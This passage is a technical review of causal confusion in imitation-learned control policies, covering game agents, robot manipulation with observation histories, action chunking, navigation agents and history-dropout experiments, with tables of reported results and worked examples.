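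In a real game, nobody can list the true causes of every action, so the researchers measure something simpler for the large models. They take a recorded sequence of frames and actions, replace some frames at random with frames from a different scene in the same game, and leave the actions as they were. The *causality score* measures how much this changes the policy's predictions:

$$S=\sum_i\sum_{k=1}^{C}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{ik}\,\|\,\tilde p_{ik}\big).$$

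The researchers divide each sequence $i$ in a batch into $C$ equal chunks and compare two predictions at the end of each chunk $k$: the policy's distribution over actions given the original frames, $p_{ik}$, and its distribution after the replacements, $\tilde p_{ik}$. A policy that only copied past actions would score zero.

The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames. The largest had about 500 million frames, or some 7,000 hours of play. The researchers compared the version of each model with the lowest test loss.

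A high score shows that a policy's predictions depend on the images, but the policy may still be copying its previous actions. The policy from the game-key example combines its last action with the current frame. When it is holding the key down and the frame also shows "down", it gives "down" odds of 171 to 1. If the frame is swapped for one that shows "up", the odds fall to 19 to 9. The two predictions differ by 0.36 nats, so the policy gets a clearly positive score. But "down" is still the most likely action in both cases, so the key can stay down forever. A policy that slowed down for billboards would also score well, because billboards are part of the image.

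Yue and colleagues found that the score keeps rising even after a model begins to overfit. Partway through training, a model trained on 30 million frames could score higher than the same model trained on 500 million. More confident predictions may explain some of this, because replacing a frame can change them more. Replacing the past actions instead, as Lee did, would measure copying more directly.

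To check whether a higher score goes with better play, the researchers also tested all four model sizes, trained on the full dataset, in two simple games of their own, with three runs per model.

| Parameters | Layers | Hovercraft race, seconds per lap | Shooting game, hits scored minus hits taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
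| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The largest model did best or tied for best in both games, but otherwise play did not improve steadily with size. Lap times followed the number of layers more closely than the number of parameters, although three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The paper's authors also preferred the largest model's play in a blind comparison of gameplay videos. They report no play results for models trained on different amounts of data, so the claim that more data improves causal reasoning rests on the score alone.

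The finding seems to contradict Codevilla and colleagues, whose driving policy stopped more often after training on more data. One difference is that the driving data came from one scripted expert in one town, while the game data came from many people playing many games. Yue and colleagues recommend increasing both the size and the diversity of the data.

A small set of human corrections may also explain the return of past actions. A person watched a trained policy play, took over when it got stuck or behaved badly, guided it back to a normal situation and returned control. Training used only the person's actions as targets. These recordings make up less than 1% of the labeled data, and their stated purpose is to reduce distribution shift, as with DAgger.

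The corrections might also reduce copying. When a person takes over from a policy that is running into a wall, the action history contains the policy's mistaken key presses, and the correct next action differs from them. Ordinary recordings contain no such examples, and the theory described earlier explains why they could help. The paper doesn't compare models trained with and without the corrections, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the improvement.

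### A Quake policy without action history

Malyshau (2026), in *Cortex*, used part of the same recordings to train a much smaller policy for one game, the 1996 shooter Quake. Cortex adds 11 million trainable parameters to an image network trained by Meta, which Malyshau left unchanged. The training data come from about 475 hours of human play.

Ten times a second, Cortex receives the last four frames, which span 300 milliseconds, but no past actions. It predicts how far to move the mouse and, for each of 36 keys and mouse buttons, the probability that the player is holding it down. A separate program compares the chosen keys with those already down and presses or releases them as needed, so the policy doesn't need the current key states as input.

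Malyshau tested it on the first level of the game in two batches of 20 episodes, each lasting two minutes of game time. Cortex never finished the level, but it got through the opening section, which includes a door and a room with a button, in all 40 episodes. It killed at least one enemy in 38 episodes and died in 33. It never stood still for longer than 3.9 seconds, but in the recordings it often got stuck looking at a nearby wall or at water.

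He also tried a version that received the keys held on the previous step. He reports that this input gives the network a shortcut for predicting the next keys and leads to *self-lock*, in which the policy repeats an action because its input shows that it has just taken it. Hiding the input half the time during training reduced the problem but did not make the policy better overall than plain Cortex. He gives no results for the version that received the previous keys on every step, so the evidence for the failure is the designer's description, as it is for Pixels2Play-0.1.

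Other changes raised the offline F1 score without improving play. F1 combines the share of predicted key presses that are correct with the share of the player's key presses that the policy predicts. To measure progress, Malyshau placed 15 waypoints along the route, numbered 0 to 14, and recorded the highest one the policy reached.

| Version | F1 on held-out recordings | Highest waypoint in each of four episodes | Mean |
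|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.588 | 6, 4, 4, 7 | 5.25 |
| Four passes over the same training data | 0.600 | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 4.50 |
| Four times as many training examples | 0.598 | 4, 5, 4, 2 | 3.75 |
| Eight frames instead of four | 0.597 | 2, 4, 4, 7 | 4.25 |

Four episodes are very few, and Malyshau uses these tests to discard ideas, not to measure effects. Even so, all 40 episodes in the two main batches reached at least waypoint 4, while one episode of each changed version did not.

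Better prediction without better play is not a reliable sign of copying. This pattern appeared in the version with eight frames, which reveal more about past actions, but also after longer training and with more examples, which added nothing to the policy's input. The eight-frame result may therefore not be another case of history causing harm. Malyshau thinks the failures are consistent with distribution shift and with recordings in which players disagree about which way to turn, but says his results don't prove either cause.

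Training on unlabeled videos had a similar result for Pixels2Play. Yue and colleagues first trained one model on about ten times as much gameplay video, using actions guessed by another network. Compared with the same model without this stage, it had a much lower test loss and a faster lap time (38 seconds instead of 44). But its score in the shooting game fell from 28 to 24, and people comparing videos did not clearly prefer it. The team suspects that the extra videos taught it movements that don't suit the test games.

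A more detailed image had mixed effects on Cortex. The standard version receives 40 samples from a grid of 1,000 image patches. With 160 patches, Cortex predicted the recordings better but got through the opening section in only 14 of 20 episodes. With all 1,000, it died in 17 of 40 episodes, compared with 33 for the standard version, and killed 77 enemies rather than 60, but it got through the opening in 35 episodes rather than all 40. Malyshau also trained a version with more examples that resembled the situations in which Cortex had failed. Deaths fell from 15 to 10 in 20 episodes, but the policy got through the opening less reliably and made a kill in fewer episodes. Whether these versions are better depends on whether the goal is to survive or to advance.

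Malyshau ran the smallest released Pixels2Play model on the same level for five episodes. It usually got no further than the first hall, and its longest periods without moving ranged from 6.8 to 34.5 seconds. This model does receive its past actions, and its longest pauses resemble the behavior of the car that never pulls away.

The test doesn't show that copying was the cause. The two policies differ in image size, frame rate, mouse sensitivity and training data, and five episodes are little evidence about a model that plays dozens of games. When Malyshau started both policies a minute into the level instead, the Pixels2Play model typically got one waypoint further than Cortex. He also tested NitroGen, another multi-game policy, which its developers trained to act from a single frame. In one episode it stood still for 19.3 seconds, even though it had no earlier frame from which to infer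 what it had just done.

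## Robot experiments with longer histories, and the rival explanation

Park and Levine left open why more history can make a robot policy worse. The policy may copy its previous actions, or a longer input may have more ways to differ from the training data, regardless of what the input contains. Several studies from 2026 changed the length or content of the history, and a few of their comparisons can distinguish between these explanations.

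### Copying and coverage

If copying does the harm, the harm should end once the history no longer reveals what the policy has just done.

Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, while demonstrations by skilled operators contain only a small share of them. This coverage explanation doesn't depend on the histories containing any particular information. If a robot fumbles a grasp and recovers, its current camera image soon looks normal again, but the fumble stays in its input until the history no longer reaches back that far.

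As a made-up example, suppose that 1% of the frames a policy produces look unlike anything in the demonstrations. A policy that receives one frame acts on an unfamiliar input 1% of the time. If the odd frames occur independently, a policy that receives 25 frames has at least one of them in its input $1-0.99^{25}\approx 22\%$ of the time. (Real mistakes come in clusters, which lowers this figure, but they also lead to further mistakes.)

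The explanations agree about some changes to the history and disagree about others.

| Change to the history | If copying does the harm | If poor coverage does the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it while the policy runs | Less harm | Less harm |
| Retrain the policy with a short history | Less harm | Less harm |
| Keep only the most recent frames | Most of the harm stays, because these frames reveal the last action | The harm shrinks with the length |
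| Leave out the most recent frames | Little harm | Most of the harm stays |
| Replace it with noise | The harm disappears | The harm stays or grows |

Replacing a policy's history with noise is a limited test, because the noise is unlike anything in the training data. If the policy fails, this shows that a history can harm performance without revealing past actions, but a real history might still harm it in another way.

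### Half a second of history, with unlimited demonstrations

In Park and Levine's experiment with an endless stream of demonstrations, the history consisted of the current state and the 24 before it, or about half a second of movement. In their simplest task, moving a single block, 28 numbers describe a state, so the history contains 700. An action in this simulator is a change in joint positions, and neighboring states show how far each joint has just moved. The drop in success could therefore occur because the longer input makes previous actions easy to copy or because the demonstrations cover too little of the larger input space.

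They also found that validation loss can be a poor guide to success even when the policy is given no history. In two tasks, success generally did not fall after the validation loss began to rise, and the final policies did substantially better than the ones with the lowest validation loss. In two further comparisons, policies trained on 30,000 or 50,000 demonstrations did slightly worse than policies trained on 10,000 from the same source. Making the networks four times as large did not remove the difference.

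Park and Levine cite *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) for a similar, earlier observation that robot policies often improve as they overfit.

Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted policy follows the nearest recorded movement closely, which keeps the robot in familiar states. They leave a direct test to later work. The policies in these comparisons had no history to copy, so the mismatch between validation loss and success probably has a cause other than copying past actions.

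### Predicting several actions at once

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*. From one observation, the policy predicts the next $k$ actions,

$$\pi(a_t,a_{t+1},\dots,a_{t+k-1}\mid o_t),$$

and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy makes another prediction.

Chunking lets a policy continue a movement without any record of the past. Suppose a robot acts 50 times a second and a demonstrator turns a handle for one second. A policy that predicts one action at a time has to predict 50 times that the turn should continue, and a designer may be tempted to add inputs showing that the turn was already under way. A chunking policy can predict all 50 actions at once.

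If the policy does receive a history, chunking may also make copying less useful in training. In the game-key example, an action matches the next one on 95% of frames, the one ten frames later on 67% and the one 50 frames later on about 50%. Copying would still keep its lead over using the current frame in that example, because the changes are random and the frame becomes outdated just as quickly. In a robot task, however, the scene often shows that a change is coming. An image of a gripper approaching a mug suggests that the gripper will soon close, while the previous action only suggests that it will keep moving.

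Park and Levine trained policies on unlimited demonstrations and found that predicting chunks of 25 actions worked on two tasks where predicting one action at a time failed almost completely. The single-action policies received only the current state, so a harmful history cannot explain their failure.

Park and Levine considered two other reasons for the gap between the two kinds of policy. A policy that samples a new action at every step may accumulate errors faster. It may also miss the way a demonstrator's actions depend on the past, since a person follows a plan made earlier. To test the second reason, they had the scripted expert draw up a new plan at every step, so that its actions no longer depended on earlier ones. The gap shrank but did not close.

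A test with delayed observations provides some evidence against the idea that frequent decisions accumulate errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, trained policies on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that an observation from ten steps earlier predicted the human's action better than the current observation did. A policy that chose a new action at every step, but based it on an old observation, succeeded at least as often as one that carried out whole chunks.

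Park and Levine repeated the comparison with delays that varied at random from zero to nine steps. The delayed policy performed well, but not as well as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues offer a further explanation of why varied delays help. A chunking policy learns to predict actions from observations of many ages, and combining these predictions makes it more robust, as averaging several models would.

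The delay results also help narrow down why history can hurt a policy. A history of 25 states contains every observation that a policy with a delay of up to nine steps could use, yet history did not give Park and Levine's policies the same benefit as the delay. The useful information was in the input, so the problem was how the policy used the rest of it. Copying and poor coverage both remain possible explanations.

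### Shorter histories and more data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldToken*, used RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, to test how much policies depend on their history. They trained 50 policies on 23 tasks, two for each combination of five network sizes and five amounts of data. Every policy predicted actions in chunks and could use its last ten observations.

They then shortened the history only at evaluation. With a single observation, the success rate fell for all 50 policies, by 3.5 to 22.2 percentage points. With two observations, it also fell for all 50, by up to 15.1 points. With five, it barely changed.

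They also trained new policies with short histories, using one network size and 300 demonstrations per task. The table gives averages over two training runs. Action error is the typical distance between predicted and recorded actions on held-out demonstrations.

| Observations in training | Observations at evaluation | Action error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 5 | – | 47.6% |
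| 10 | 2 | – | 35.4% |
| 10 | 1 | – | 27.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.138 | 50.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.148 | 47.7% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.149 | 47.2% |

Retraining with one observation recovered nearly all of the lost success. These tasks therefore hardly require a history, but a policy trained with a history comes to depend on it. The policies mostly benefited from using the history, since removing it lowered their success. The experiment doesn't show which information they used from it, which could have been the speed of a moving object, the previous action or both.

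The action error kept falling as the history grew, while success peaked at five observations. Training with ten observations instead of five lowered success by about 2.5 points, and hiding the five oldest observations at evaluation did not reverse the drop. The drop therefore seems to come from what the policy learned with a longer history, not from what the older frames showed during a run. With two training runs per setting, however, a difference of 2.5 points is only suggestive. Yang and colleagues did not test for copying. They suggest that longer histories make a policy more sensitive to differences between the demonstrations and its own behavior, which is the coverage explanation.

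A long history can also help. In another simulated task, a robot has to rearrange three blocks in a fixed sequence of swaps, and the current image doesn't show which swap comes next. One policy succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes when it could use up to 608 past observations, or nearly two and a half minutes. When the researchers limited the same policy to 32 observations, it succeeded in 28.

They also let nine episodes continue after the blocks were in order. In five of them, the policy was still making correct swaps after its earliest observations had dropped out of the history. The longest run reached 31 correct swaps in about 14 minutes, although no demonstration had more than five. So a history unlike any in the training data doesn't have to cause failure, at least when the task repeats itself.

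The amount of data and the type of network matter too. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 200 diffusion policies with different history lengths and three amounts of data per task. For lifting an object, a history of up to 20 observations did no harm even with the least data. For pushing a T-shaped block, which can easily slip out of position, a long history lowered success when data were scarce, and the drop shrank as they added more data.

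Two of the tasks make it possible to assess a policy's memory separately from its skill. In both, the robot must move a block to the center and then return it to where it started, by grasping it in one task and pushing it in the other. Policies with long histories usually returned the block to the correct place if they managed both movements, and most of their failures came from handling the block badly. They could remember where the block had started, but the longer input had made the basic movements harder to learn.

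Changing only the network also changed the result. With the same data and the same long history, a common transformer-based design failed badly on several tasks, while a convolutional network that uses attention to look up past observations did much better. Neither explanation, as stated so far, accounts for this difference, because both networks had the same information about past actions and were trained on the same situations. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that policies with long histories overfit when data are scarce and then drift further from familiar situations. They add that nobody has rigorously tested how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

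More data helped in these experiments, while Park and Levine's policies did worse when given history, despite unlimited data. The results are compatible, because more demonstrations improve coverage only if they contain new situations, and Park and Levine deliberately scripted theirs to follow narrow paths.

### A few key frames instead of the whole past

Sobol Mark and colleagues tried to improve coverage without collecting more data. Their method, Big Picture Policies (BPP), gives the policy the current observation and a few *key frames*, images of moments that matter for the task. For a robot that adds two spoonfuls of sugar to coffee, a key frame would show sugar dropping into the cup. Two attempts then give the policy similar inputs even if the robot fumbles more often in one of them.

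A separate vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks out the key frames. Once a second, it receives the latest camera images with a question such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. If it answers yes several times in a row, the policy receives only the first of these frames. Each answer takes three to five seconds, so the researchers also withhold each key frame from the policy for three seconds during training.

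The experiments tested the method on a two-armed robot with four tasks: finding a key in one of six drawers, moving two handfuls of marshmallows and pressing a button, swapping a mug in a coffee machine, and taking apart a stack of colored pieces and rebuilding it. All the policies predicted chunks of 50 actions, or one second of movement.

| Task | Current observation only | Evenly spaced past frames | Key frames |
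|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Mug replacement | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle (share completed) | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

The strongest alternative, which also trains the policy to predict its past actions, averaged 31.8%. These tests are small. The drawer search had 18 trials per policy, so 33.3% is six successes. In the stacking puzzle, the key-frame policy completed the whole task in only two of 18 trials.

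The spacing of the frames makes copying an unlikely reason for the poor results with evenly spaced frames. These frames were three to eight seconds apart, and the robot acts 50 times a second, so the most recent past frame was at least 150 actions old. It could reveal very little about the previous action. (The current joint positions do reveal roughly where the robot was last told to move, but every policy in the table receives those.)

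On the marshmallow task, the policy with evenly spaced frames sometimes made the dropping movement with an empty gripper, or reached for marshmallows again when it already held some. It seemed to replay the sequence of a demonstration regardless of the current image. These failures fit the broad definition of causal confusion, but the policy was not repeating its last action.

Further evidence on coverage comes from a simulated task in which a robot enters the password 1112134 on a keypad. The policy has to track how many buttons it has pressed, because after a 1 the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3. The researchers trained a classifier to predict this count from the policy's internal features. The classifier did well on expert recordings, but on recordings of the policy's own behavior, its accuracy fell almost to chance for policies trained to predict chunks of ten actions. For policies trained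 on chunks of 50, accuracy fell less, but still substantially.

The longer chunks also raised the success of policies with history, but chunk length made little difference to a policy that was given the number of buttons pressed. A policy that predicted 50 actions but carried out only ten before predicting again still did much better than one trained to predict ten. The benefit therefore comes largely from what the policy learns by predicting further ahead.

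Next, the researchers trained the policy both to act and to report the number of pressed buttons, which is exactly what it needs from its history. The reports became more accurate on new expert recordings. On the policy's own runs, however, accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, barely better than guessing among seven possibilities, and success fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that expert recordings alone don't teach the policy to recognize its progress after its own mistakes.

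The experiment supports them, but less firmly than it would seem from the numbers. If each version was tested on its own runs, the policy that behaved worse also gave the classifier more unusual histories as input. The low accuracy would then be partly a result of the policy's failures and not only their cause.

Adding demonstrations for mug replacement at first made the policy with evenly spaced frames worse, but with enough of them it matched the key-frame policy. The researchers had 900 demonstrations for this task and used 200 in the main comparison. The type of network may also matter. BPP and the policies it was compared with all used diffusion transformers. Agarwal and colleagues found that a related design did badly with long histories. On their own version of the marshmallow task, they achieved high success with an unfiltered history of 92 observations and only 100 demonstrations,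 though with a different robot and setting.

### Noise in place of memory

*MOON* (2026) tests the two explanations most directly. It studies four navigation policies that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. At each step the agent moves forward 25 centimeters, turns by 15 degrees or stops. Without changing the policies, the researchers paused them at chosen moments, altered their history and let them continue from the same position.

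The history helped agents on the correct route, where erasing it halfway through lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%. Once an agent had strayed more than two meters from the route, erasing the history raised success from 13.7% to 28.6%. Both effects appeared in all four policies.

With their history intact, the policies often failed to turn back. The next table shows how often an agent that had just moved forward made no turn in its next few actions. The expert takes the shortest path from the same position.

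| Situation | Expert | Policy with its history | Policy with the history erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the route | 31.0% | 49.5% | 20.4% |
| Just after leaving the route | 1.9% | 48.1% | 10.9% |
| At least ten steps later | 4.8% | 46.8% | 9.3% |

The policies went straight about as often off the route as on it, although the expert almost always turned when off the route. The researchers call this *behavioral inertia*. Because it looks like copying, they replaced the history at 779 moments at least ten steps after the agent had left the route. With the history erased, the agents reached the goal 26.3% of the time. The table shows the drop from that figure.

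| History given to the policy | Loss of success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Complete | 13.2 |
| Complete, in shuffled order | 13.0 |
| A full-length history from another building | 12.5 |
| Only the part up to leaving the route | 10.0 |
| Copies of the current frame, same length | 8.7 |
| Noise, same length | 7.7 |
| Only the last two steps | 3.5 |
| Four steps from another building | 1.4 |

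Noise contains no information about past actions, yet it did well over half as much harm as the real history. Copies of the current frame did about two thirds as much, though they are a less neutral replacement because an unchanging view could suggest that the agent has been standing still. If copying were the only problem, the policy would have recovered when noise replaced its history.

The effect of length is even harder to explain by copying. The last two steps are the best source of information about the previous action, but they accounted for only about a quarter of the harm, and the harm grew as the history became longer. Two of the policies receive a fixed number of frames, seven or eight, so a longer history spaces these frames further apart, which should make recent movements harder to recover.

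The researchers also rebuilt some histories to show an expert following the route as far as possible and then walking to the agent's current position. For three of the policies, these histories lowered performance by between 13.3 and 16.6 points, about as much as the policies' own histories did. Most of the harm therefore didn't depend on a record of the policy's own mistakes. The researchers conclude that the presence and length of a history matter more than its content.

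Copying could still explain some of the results. About five of the 13.2 points disappeared when noise replaced the real history, and copying could account for those. It could account for more if noise is harmful in itself because it is so unfamiliar. The histories from another building may have ended with a forward movement, which a copying policy would repeat. The policies also differed in ways the averages don't show. When the history was shuffled, the share of cases in which NaVILA went on without a turn just after leaving the route fell from 68.7% to 48.4%, while the share for Uni-NaVid rose from 52.1% to 73.0%, so the order of the history clearly affected both. The researchers report no such shares for noise, so it is unclear whether noise also stopped the agents from turning or made them fail in some other way.

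*MOON* also uses the finding to improve a fifth policy. One added module estimates when the agent has left the route and erases its history. Another, trained by reinforcement learning from those moments, takes over the steering. Together they raised success from 63.8% to 69.0% on one benchmark. Erasing the history without the new steering module gave 65.6%, and erasing it at random moments lowered success to 58.2%. When the new module took over but the old history stayed, success was 67.4%, which is not reliably different from the full system. The steering module had apparently learned to cope with a misleading history by practicing from the agent's own off-route positions, much as a policy trained with DAgger would.

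### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Removing the history, or retraining without it, cannot show whether a policy fails because of copying or poor coverage, because the history is the source of both problems. Adding more varied demonstrations cannot settle the question either, since they improve coverage and also give the policy more examples in which the previous action is a poor predictor of the correct one. The action-predictability test is also inconclusive, because a failing policy's actions can be predictable even when it isn't copying.

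Comparisons are more informative when they change the information in a history but keep its length, or when they use only old frames or only recent ones. On this evidence, copying the previous action is not the main problem for the navigation policies and is unlikely to explain the two-armed robot's results. It was the main problem for Lee's drone, whose output largely followed the last command in its input.

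Testing for copying as directly with camera images or joint positions would require two histories that end in the same state but reach it by different last movements, both similar to ones in the demonstrations. If the policy's next action tracked the last movement, the policy would be copying. Park and Levine's simulator is well suited to this test because its scripted expert can supply the correct action from any state.

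## Trials of hiding the history during training

Removing past actions from the input, as in Pixels2Play-0.1, can also remove information the policy needs. History dropout is a compromise that hides the history in some training examples and leaves it in the rest, so the policy can use it but can't always rely on it.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used the method in *ChauffeurNet* to train a driving policy for Waymo, a self-driving car company. They illustrate the problem with a stop sign. Drivers slow down before they stop, so a policy can learn to stop only when its recent positions show that it is already slowing down. When the policy drives by itself, nothing makes it start slowing down, so it drives past the sign.

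Training with history dropout handles each example in three steps:

1. Take a recorded observation, the history before it and the expert's action.
2. With probability $q$, replace the history with a blank. (Bansal and colleagues set $q$ to 0.5.)
3. Adjust the network to predict the expert's action from what remains.

When the policy runs, it receives its full history at every step.

### A blank or a random value

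An engineer can replace the previous action with a blank, which the network can distinguish from a real action, or with a random value that looks like one. This choice determines whether copying still reduces the policy's training error.

With a blank, written $\varnothing$, the training loss is a weighted sum of two tasks:

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb E\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,a_{t-1})\big]+q\,\mathbb E\big[-\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

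A large enough network can minimize both terms of the loss separately by learning to use the image when the previous action is blanked out and to copy the previous action when it is present. Since the policy always receives its previous action when it runs, it copies as much as before.

This calculation continues the made-up game-key example and doesn't come from a publication. The expert's previous action correctly predicts the current one on 95% of frames, and the image does on 90%. The lowest possible loss is 0.119 with both inputs and 0.325 with the image alone. If training blanks out the previous action on half of the frames, the lowest possible loss is the average of the two, 0.222. But when the previous action is present and the image contradicts it, the odds still favor the previous action by 19 to 9, so the policy keeps the key pressed.

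Now suppose that training replaces the previous action with a coin flip on a share $r$ of frames, and the network can't tell which ones. The input then shows the right key state with probability

$$0.95(1-r)+0.5r=0.95-0.45r.$$

The input's accuracy falls below the image's 90% once $r$ exceeds about 11%. Above that, the most likely action is the one the image indicates. At $r=0.5$, the input is correct 72.5% of the time, so its odds of being right drop from 19:1 to about 2.6:1. If the image contradicts it, the odds favor the image by 9 to 2.6, so the policy releases the key.

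| Previous action in training | Lowest training loss (nats) | Frames right when it acts, likeliest action | Frames right when it acts, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always present | 0.119 | 50% | 82% |
| Blank on half of the frames | 0.222 | 50% | 82% |
| Coin flip on half of the frames | 0.286 | 90% | 85% |
| Never present | 0.325 | 90% | 82% |

At higher frame rates, training has to replace the previous action with a coin flip more often. At 100 frames a second, with the key still changing once a second, the previous action matches the current one on 99% of frames. Training would have to replace it more than 18% of the time before the most likely action was the one the image indicates.

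Random values also weaken legitimate uses of the past. In the thermostat example, when the temperature is between the two thresholds, only the previous setting indicates the correct action. If training replaces that setting with a coin flip half of the time, the value the policy sees matches the correct action only 75% of the time. A policy that takes the most likely action would still leave the heating as it was, but one that samples its actions would switch it by mistake on a quarter of those steps.

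The random value must also be plausible. If a random speed reading contradicts the speed shown by two camera frames, the network can detect the replacement and treat it as a blank.

Blanking the previous action can still help when the input contains enough information but the network hasn't learned to use it. Suppose the image in the key example were perfectly reliable. Without dropout, a network that has learned to copy needs the image on only 5% of frames. If the previous action is blanked on half of the frames, the network needs the image far more often. Once it has learned to read the image, it can also do so when the previous action is present, since this lowers the loss there too.

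An engineer could instead keep using blanks when the policy runs. With a blank at every step, the policy in the original key example would follow the image and be right 90% of the time. But this is just action masking, and half of the training would cover a situation that never occurs when the policy runs. With a blank on a random half of the steps, the policy would be right about 86% of the time, because each blank gives it a chance to correct a key it has been holding by mistake.

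### What six trials hid

Published trials of history dropout and similar methods have mixed results. They differ in what they hide and in the baselines they compare against.

| Trial | What training hides | Comparison policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, driving | All past positions, in half of the examples | None without dropout | Effect unknown |
| De Haan and colleagues, control tasks and Atari | Every input, half of the time | All inputs always visible | Better in three of five tasks |
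| Wen and colleagues, simulated robots | Parts of the earlier reading | Both readings always visible | Worse in five of six tasks |
| Malyshau, Quake | All previous keys, half of the time | No previous keys | About the same |
| Lee, drone | Velocity and last command, half of the time | Policies from earlier DAgger rounds | No clear difference |
| Park, Seo and colleagues, Atari | Whole objects in the image | Nothing hidden | Mean score 32 points higher |

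De Haan and colleagues' dropout policy is the random-mask network described earlier, run with every input visible. During training, the masks hide other inputs as well as the history. They hide the true causes of the expert's action as often as the previous action, and the network always receives information about which inputs are hidden.

This policy beat plain cloning on MountainCar and Hopper. In those tasks the inputs contain everything the expert used, so better learning can solve the problem. Among the Atari games, dropout helped only in UpNDown, not in Pong or Enduro.

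One possible reason is that the policy runs with every input visible, which rarely happens in training. One mask in eight leaves everything visible in MountainCar, but only about one in a billion does in Pong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the UpNDown policy takes 50 numbers as input.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the misleading information came from an earlier reading of the robot's joint positions. They applied a standard dropout layer to that reading. Such a layer normally hides each number separately by replacing it with zero.

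Compared with plain cloning from two readings, dropout lowered the reward from 293 to 223 in Hopper and from 820 to 406 in HalfCheetah. The reward rose only in Humanoid, from 565 to 577, far less than the variation between runs. In five of the six tasks, the dropout policy scored below a policy that received only the current reading. The gap was clearest in Ant, where the dropout policy scored 830, the policy with one reading 1,300 and the policy with two readings 1,750.

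Wen and colleagues argue that dropout was designed for a single misleading input, whereas in their tasks the policy has to infer the previous action from many joint positions. If dropout hides half of the earlier positions, the other half still show how the corresponding joints have moved.

The zeros may also do harm, because zero is a possible joint position. If a joint is now at 0.3 and its earlier position is replaced by 0, the joint seems to have moved when it may have been still. The network may then learn to rely less on its estimates of velocity as well as its estimates of the previous action. That would explain why dropout removed about half of the large gain from the second reading in HalfCheetah. It doesn't explain why dropout did worse than a single reading in Ant, since a policy with one reading has no velocity information.

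OREO, a method by Park, Seo and colleagues, hides whole objects during training. A compression network first assigns a code to each image region, and regions that look alike tend to get the same code. The method then picks codes at random and hides every region that has one of them. This can hide the whole digit that shows the previous action, without anyone having to label it as misleading.

In the games with the digit, OREO's mean score was about 105% of a human player's, higher than plain cloning scored even without the digit. But since OREO gained just as much in the games without the digit, hiding objects probably helps the policy use images better in general.

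### When another input reveals the previous action

Hiding the history has little effect if the policy can reconstruct it from other inputs. Park, Seo and colleagues' policies received a single frame, so without the digit they had little evidence of the last action. Similarly, Bansal and colleagues' driving policy receives an overhead drawing of the roads, the planned route, the traffic lights and nearby vehicles. The only input that gives the car's speed is a trail of points showing its positions over the last eight seconds.

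In one example, hiding the trail of past positions made the policy's prediction of the car's next position very uncertain along the direction of travel, because the policy no longer had the information needed to infer the car's speed.

This form of dropout may also help a car that has stopped. After eight seconds without moving, all its past positions fall on one point. Its trail then looks the same as in the half of the training examples where dropout replaced the trail with a single point. In those examples, the network had to choose a movement from the scene. Most of them came from moving cars, because Bansal and colleagues also removed long stops from the training data. They didn't separately test whether dropout helps stopped cars.

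Lee's drone policy kept copying even when it could no longer use its last command. It copied the measured velocity instead, which follows the command closely. Lee later tried to remove the copying in policies trained with DAgger. A planner that knew the position of every tree labeled the states the policy reached and took over when the drone was in danger. After one round, the policy succeeded in 12 of the 60 missions in which plain cloning had failed. Across all 180 test missions, it succeeded in 38 after the first round and 23 after the second.

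For the third round, Lee trained one policy without the last command and another without either the last command or the velocity. A third policy used what he calls *state dropout*, which replaces both inputs with their training averages in half of the training examples. (He also tried giving some examples more weight, without hiding anything.)

The table shows how much each policy's output changed when Lee replaced one input with the same input from another recorded frame. The last column gives each policy's success rate in 180 missions.

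| Training | Change from swapping last command (m/s) | Change from swapping velocity (m/s) | Change from swapping image (m/s) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DAgger round, all inputs | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 21.1% |
| Two rounds, all inputs | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, no last command | – | 1.10 | – | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, no last command or velocity | – | – | 0.43 | 13.3% |
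| Three rounds, state dropout | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 15.6% |

State dropout hid both inputs at once, so the network couldn't switch from one to the other. The network still copied the last command when that input was present. Replacing the command with one from another frame brought the output within 0.28 meters per second of the expert's action in that frame, and left it 0.84 meters per second from the expert's action in the original frame.

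The calculation predicts this result for a blank. Velocity and last command together consist of seven numbers, and in a real flight all seven would almost never equal their averages at once, so the network can recognize the replacement.

The swap tests used recorded expert flights, where copying works well, so they may make the policies seem less responsive than they are in use. On flights by the first-round policy, swapping the image changed that policy's output by a median of 0.17 meters per second, and by 1.41 or more in a tenth of cases. But on flights by the second-round policy, swapping the last command still changed both policies' outputs by more than 1 meter per second. Both policies had begun to respond to the trees but still relied on the last command.

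The policy without either input responded to the image but didn't fly much better. Its median error on expert recordings was 0.31 meters per second, compared with 0.04 for the policy with state dropout. Some information about the last command still reached it through a part of the network that predicts a compact numerical summary of the next camera frame. It succeeded in 24 of 180 missions, which suggests that preventing most of the copying wasn't enough to teach it to fly well from the image.

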